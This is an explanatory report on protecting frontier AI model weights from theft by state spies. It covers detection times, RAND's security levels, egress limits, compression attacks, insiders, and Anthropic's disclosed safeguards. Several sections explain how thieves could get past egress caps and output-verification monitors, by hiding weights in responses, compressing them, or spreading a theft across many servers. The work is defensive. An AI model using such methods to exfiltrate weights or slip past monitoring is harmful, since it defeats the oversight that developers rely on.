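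The evidence about time is strong, but the evidence about theft is weaker. Sophos' interval covers only cases in which attackers stole something, so it leaves out every intrusion that defenders stopped before any theft. Mandiant found evidence of data theft in 40% of its 2025 investigations. Some of the other 60% probably involved thefts that left no trace, but theft before detection is clearly not the rule in every kind of intrusion. Mandiant doesn't give a separate figure for espionage.

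Many of the thefts it did find were also small. The attackers often wanted credentials and information about the network, which they could use to get further in. An intruder can copy a password file in a second, so these cases don't show whether anyone would notice a terabyte leaving the network.

An intruder inside a company's network may still be unable to read its model weights. Cathedral's agents got into Anthropic's business systems but, according to Anthropic, didn't reach the weights. A long dwell time gives an intruder more chances to reach them, but the published figures don't show how often intruders would succeed.

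### The case that weights are easier to guard

An AI developer knows that a state would want its weights, whereas most victims of espionage don't know which emails or designs a spy will want. The developer can therefore organise its defences around the weights by keeping them on a small number of dedicated systems, giving few people access and investigating every unusual connection. Analysts can then concentrate on one boundary that very little data should cross, rather than having to recognise a spy among thousands of employees.

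A developer can also plant a fake copy of the weights that nobody has a legitimate reason to open. Opening it sets off an alert, however quietly the intruder got in. RAND includes such traps, called honeypots, among its recommended measures, although it notes that many experts consider them ineffective.

The most important advantage is the egress limit, because it can work even if detection fails. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes caps built into the hardware that prevent weights from leaving "even if attempts go undetected". With a cap, the minimum transfer time in days is the amount of data the thief needs divided by the amount allowed out per day. If the hardware enforces the cap, an intruder can't change it through compromised software.

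Slowing a theft also makes the stolen weights less valuable. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes thefts that finish before anyone can react, thefts over days or weeks that a response team can interrupt, and thefts so slow that the model may be out of date by the end. A developer that can force a thief into the slowest range doesn't have to make theft impossible.

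This case depends on the weights being only on a few well-guarded systems, because an egress limit on a data centre does not protect a copy on a laptop. A speaker in *Security*, an undated talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expects this to become less common.

Cloud providers may be another gap in detection. The forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate spies, which would include any working for Google, Microsoft or Amazon. Someone inside a company that runs the data centre might reach the weights without entering the developer's own network, which its analysts monitor.

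### What RAND's security levels require

RAND interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, according to the attackers each should stop. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of the monitoring it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A log of who accessed the weights |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Logs of all sensitive activity, searches for stray copies, responders on call at all hours |
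| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Automatic alerts for unusual traffic, manual checks, honeypots |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state groups | Logs that nobody can edit, an alert for any traffic without a known purpose, practice thefts |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Review by several people of anything that leaves an isolated network |

A state that badly wanted a leading model would probably make the theft a top priority, so defending against it would require SL5 security. RAND wrote in 2024 that reaching this level was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

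The monitoring at SL4 differs most from what ordinary companies do. Staff list the few kinds of communication that should occur and investigate everything else, rather than looking for signs of an attack. That suits a small system with a narrow purpose but would be unworkable across a whole company. SL4 also includes software that continually tries to send data out of the protected system, to test the developer's barriers and alerts. But RAND's levels set no maximum time for detecting or stopping a theft, so a developer could adopt every listed measure and still be too slow to stop one.

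Thiergart and colleagues published the first draft of a fuller SL5 standard in March 2026 for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security staff from AI developers. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, a budget of up to $1 billion and years to work. The draft specifies a network with no outside connection, with the weights held in separate enclaves inside it. The task force wants developers to have this level of security as an option by 2028 or 2029, so even its supporters don't expect it to be in general use yet.

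### How tight are the proposed limits?

RAND suggests a different limit at each of the top three levels. The last column follows RAND's advice to assume that a thief needs no more than a tenth of the weights' full size.

| Suggested limit | Amount for a 1 TB model | Time to send all of it | Time to send a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3, researchers running their own code: under 1% of the weights a year | Under 10 GB a year | Over 100 years | Over 10 years |
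| SL4, all connections: about 5% of the weights a year | 50 GB a year | 20 years | 2 years |
| SL5, isolated network: 50 GB a month | 600 GB a year | 20 months | 2 months |

For a model of this size, the SL5 limit is looser than the SL4 limit, but it is a fixed amount and includes discs and documents that people carry out after a review. The SL4 limit on network connections still applies. The two limits would be equal for a 12 TB model.

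Under the simple model, defenders with a median detection time of 122 days have a 98% chance of noticing a theft that takes two years, but only a 29% chance of noticing one that takes two months. The SL5 figure therefore depends heavily on whether reviewers would recognise pieces of the weights among the data they approve.

RAND's examples also show how per-account limits can add up. RAND suggests that each approved researcher could have a quota of 1 GB a month, with a maximum of perhaps 50 accounts. Together the accounts could take out 600 GB a year, or 60% of a 1 TB model. Unless the developer also capped the total, an intruder who had taken over many accounts would be far less restricted than the 1% limit implies.

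Some of the experts told RAND that these limits were extremely useful and would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and very damaging to that work.

### Smaller and compressed models

RAND makes its tenfold allowance because a thief may need far less than the full file. According to RAND, versions of models that store each parameter in four bits perform fairly well, so a model stored at 16 bits per parameter can shrink to a quarter of its size. Some models are also made up of many specialised parts, and a thief might get dangerous capabilities from a fraction of them.

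Brown and colleagues found that the allowance may be too small. Developers need compressed models to run efficiently, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with some extra training. The researchers estimate that compression by a factor of 16 to 100 could cut the time for a theft from months to days. At a factor of 32, which they use in their main example, a theft that would take 20 years under RAND's SL4 limit would take seven and a half months.

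The experiments don't establish that this would work on a leading model, because the researchers repaired and tested only models with up to 7 billion parameters. After heavy compression, a very small model lost little of its ability, but a larger one that was retrained less lost much more. Measurements of the compressed weights suggest that bigger models might compress better, which would make them easier to steal. Until somebody tests this on a leading model, a developer can't safely base its limit on the file size.

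Small models are harder to protect even without new methods. A model with 100 billion parameters at four bits each is 50 GB, which an intruder could send out in 11 hours at 10 Mbit/s. RAND warns that egress limits may become unworkable if much smaller models gain dangerous capabilities.

Size limits also can't protect the knowledge of how to build a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five levels to research methods and design know-how, some of which a person can pass on in a short conversation. A spy who failed to copy the weights could still have stolen valuable knowledge, and the usual dwell-time figures would apply to that theft.

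### Can a public service have a tight limit?

A developer that sells access to a model has to let the model's answers leave its network. Brown and colleagues assume 100 million daily users who each receive about ten pages of text. That comes to 3 TB a day, almost the size of their model's weights (3.6 TB). With images, sound or video, the total would be many times larger.

RAND's SL4 limit would allow 180 GB a year for a model of that size. If the limit applied to each protected copy separately, the developer would need about 6,000 copies to serve all its users. Compressing the text would reduce that number, but probably not to just a few. Running thousands of copies also weakens the argument that the weights are stored on only a few systems. As Rinberg and colleagues point out, someone who controlled 10,000 servers could take a ten-thousandth of the weights from each.

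The sceptics among RAND's experts therefore seem to be right about public services, if a cap on volume is the only defence. Their objection is much weaker for a model that a developer uses only internally. The network that Thiergart and colleagues describe has no public connections and is mainly meant to protect AI systems that do research inside the company. Their limit also assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs that must cross the boundary.

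A thief who controlled the servers of a public service could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking responses, so researchers have proposed checking the responses as well as counting them. In the scheme by Rinberg and colleagues, a separate trusted server repeats some of the model's calculations and checks whether the model would have produced those responses. In a test on a model with 30 billion parameters, this left less than 0.5% of the traffic available for hidden data. For a 1 TB model that sends out 1 TB a day, the fastest possible theft would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

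With a 122-day median, the scheme raises the chance of detecting the intruder during the theft from 0.6% to 68%. It needs a checking server that the intruder hasn't also taken over, and it covers only this one route out of the network.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) tests a monitor that builds up evidence over many responses rather than judging each one alone. The monitor quickly detected attackers who didn't adapt to the way the model chooses its words, and raised no false alarms in 1,000 simulated streams of normal traffic. Its success against better-informed attackers depended on the model and on how fast they took data. So even specialised monitoring seems to have a speed below which a careful thief can stay hidden, and its practical value depends on whether that speed is slow enough to make the theft pointless.

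### Insiders and physical theft

An employee who can copy the weights to a portable drive avoids the network limit. At 500 MB a second, copying takes 33 minutes. Dwell time is hardly meaningful here because the employee had legitimate access from the start.

The main defence is to stop anyone from reading the whole weights file. At SL3, RAND recommends that staff use the weights only through restricted software or in a room that has no outside connections and that electronic devices may not enter or leave. Its experts disagreed about how many people should have access. Some argued that weights can't be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

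Colleagues may notice an insider before any software does. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of stealing data. In almost 40% of cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. The study covers only people who were caught, so colleagues probably notice a smaller share of all such thieves, and those who notice may not report it.

Tight network limits can create a physical risk. In the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, transfers too large for the limit have to travel on encrypted drives, so staff would sometimes carry complete models between buildings. A thief would need the decryption keys as well as the drive. The draft also requires two people to be present in sensitive areas and bans wireless devices there. These measures make it harder to act alone, but a state could recruit or threaten two people.

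### What Anthropic has disclosed

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit the flow of data out of its network, along with more than 100 other security measures. (ASL-3, or AI Safety Level 3, is Anthropic's own standard and differs from RAND's SL3.) Anthropic's systems can block traffic when bandwidth use is unusual. The company expects to lower the limits over time until even a thief who had broken into much of the company would find it very difficult to get the weights out before being detected. It also requires two people to authorise access to weights.

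That is the right goal in terms of B and X, because it ties the speed of the theft to the speed of detection. But the announcement doesn't give the limit or the size of the weights, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. It also omits how fast Anthropic detects unusual traffic.

The protections also weren't designed mainly for state intruders. Anthropic's safety policy in May 2025 judged them by whether they protected weights against non-state attackers. The policy, as quoted in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, also covered state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods, but it excluded insiders who were sophisticated or working for a state. Anthropic hadn't promised to stop a spy agency that chose it as a target and developed a new method of attack.

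Anthropic published a rewritten version of the policy in February 2026. The original committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an unofficial summary, says the new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The summary adds that one company may be unable to achieve the higher levels of protection, and cites RAND's judgement about state attackers.

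The newest version found of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is 3.4, which took effect on 8 July. It provides for regular risk reports and outside reviewers. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the August report has an appendix on weight security, although cyberattacks are not one of the policy's four main threats. The report also disclosed that Anthropic had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen how people use its models. Those filters don't guard the weights, but if a gap in the monitoring of outgoing traffic went unnoticed for that long, it would outlast a 1 TB transfer at 1 Mbit/s, and the egress limit would have to stop the theft alone.
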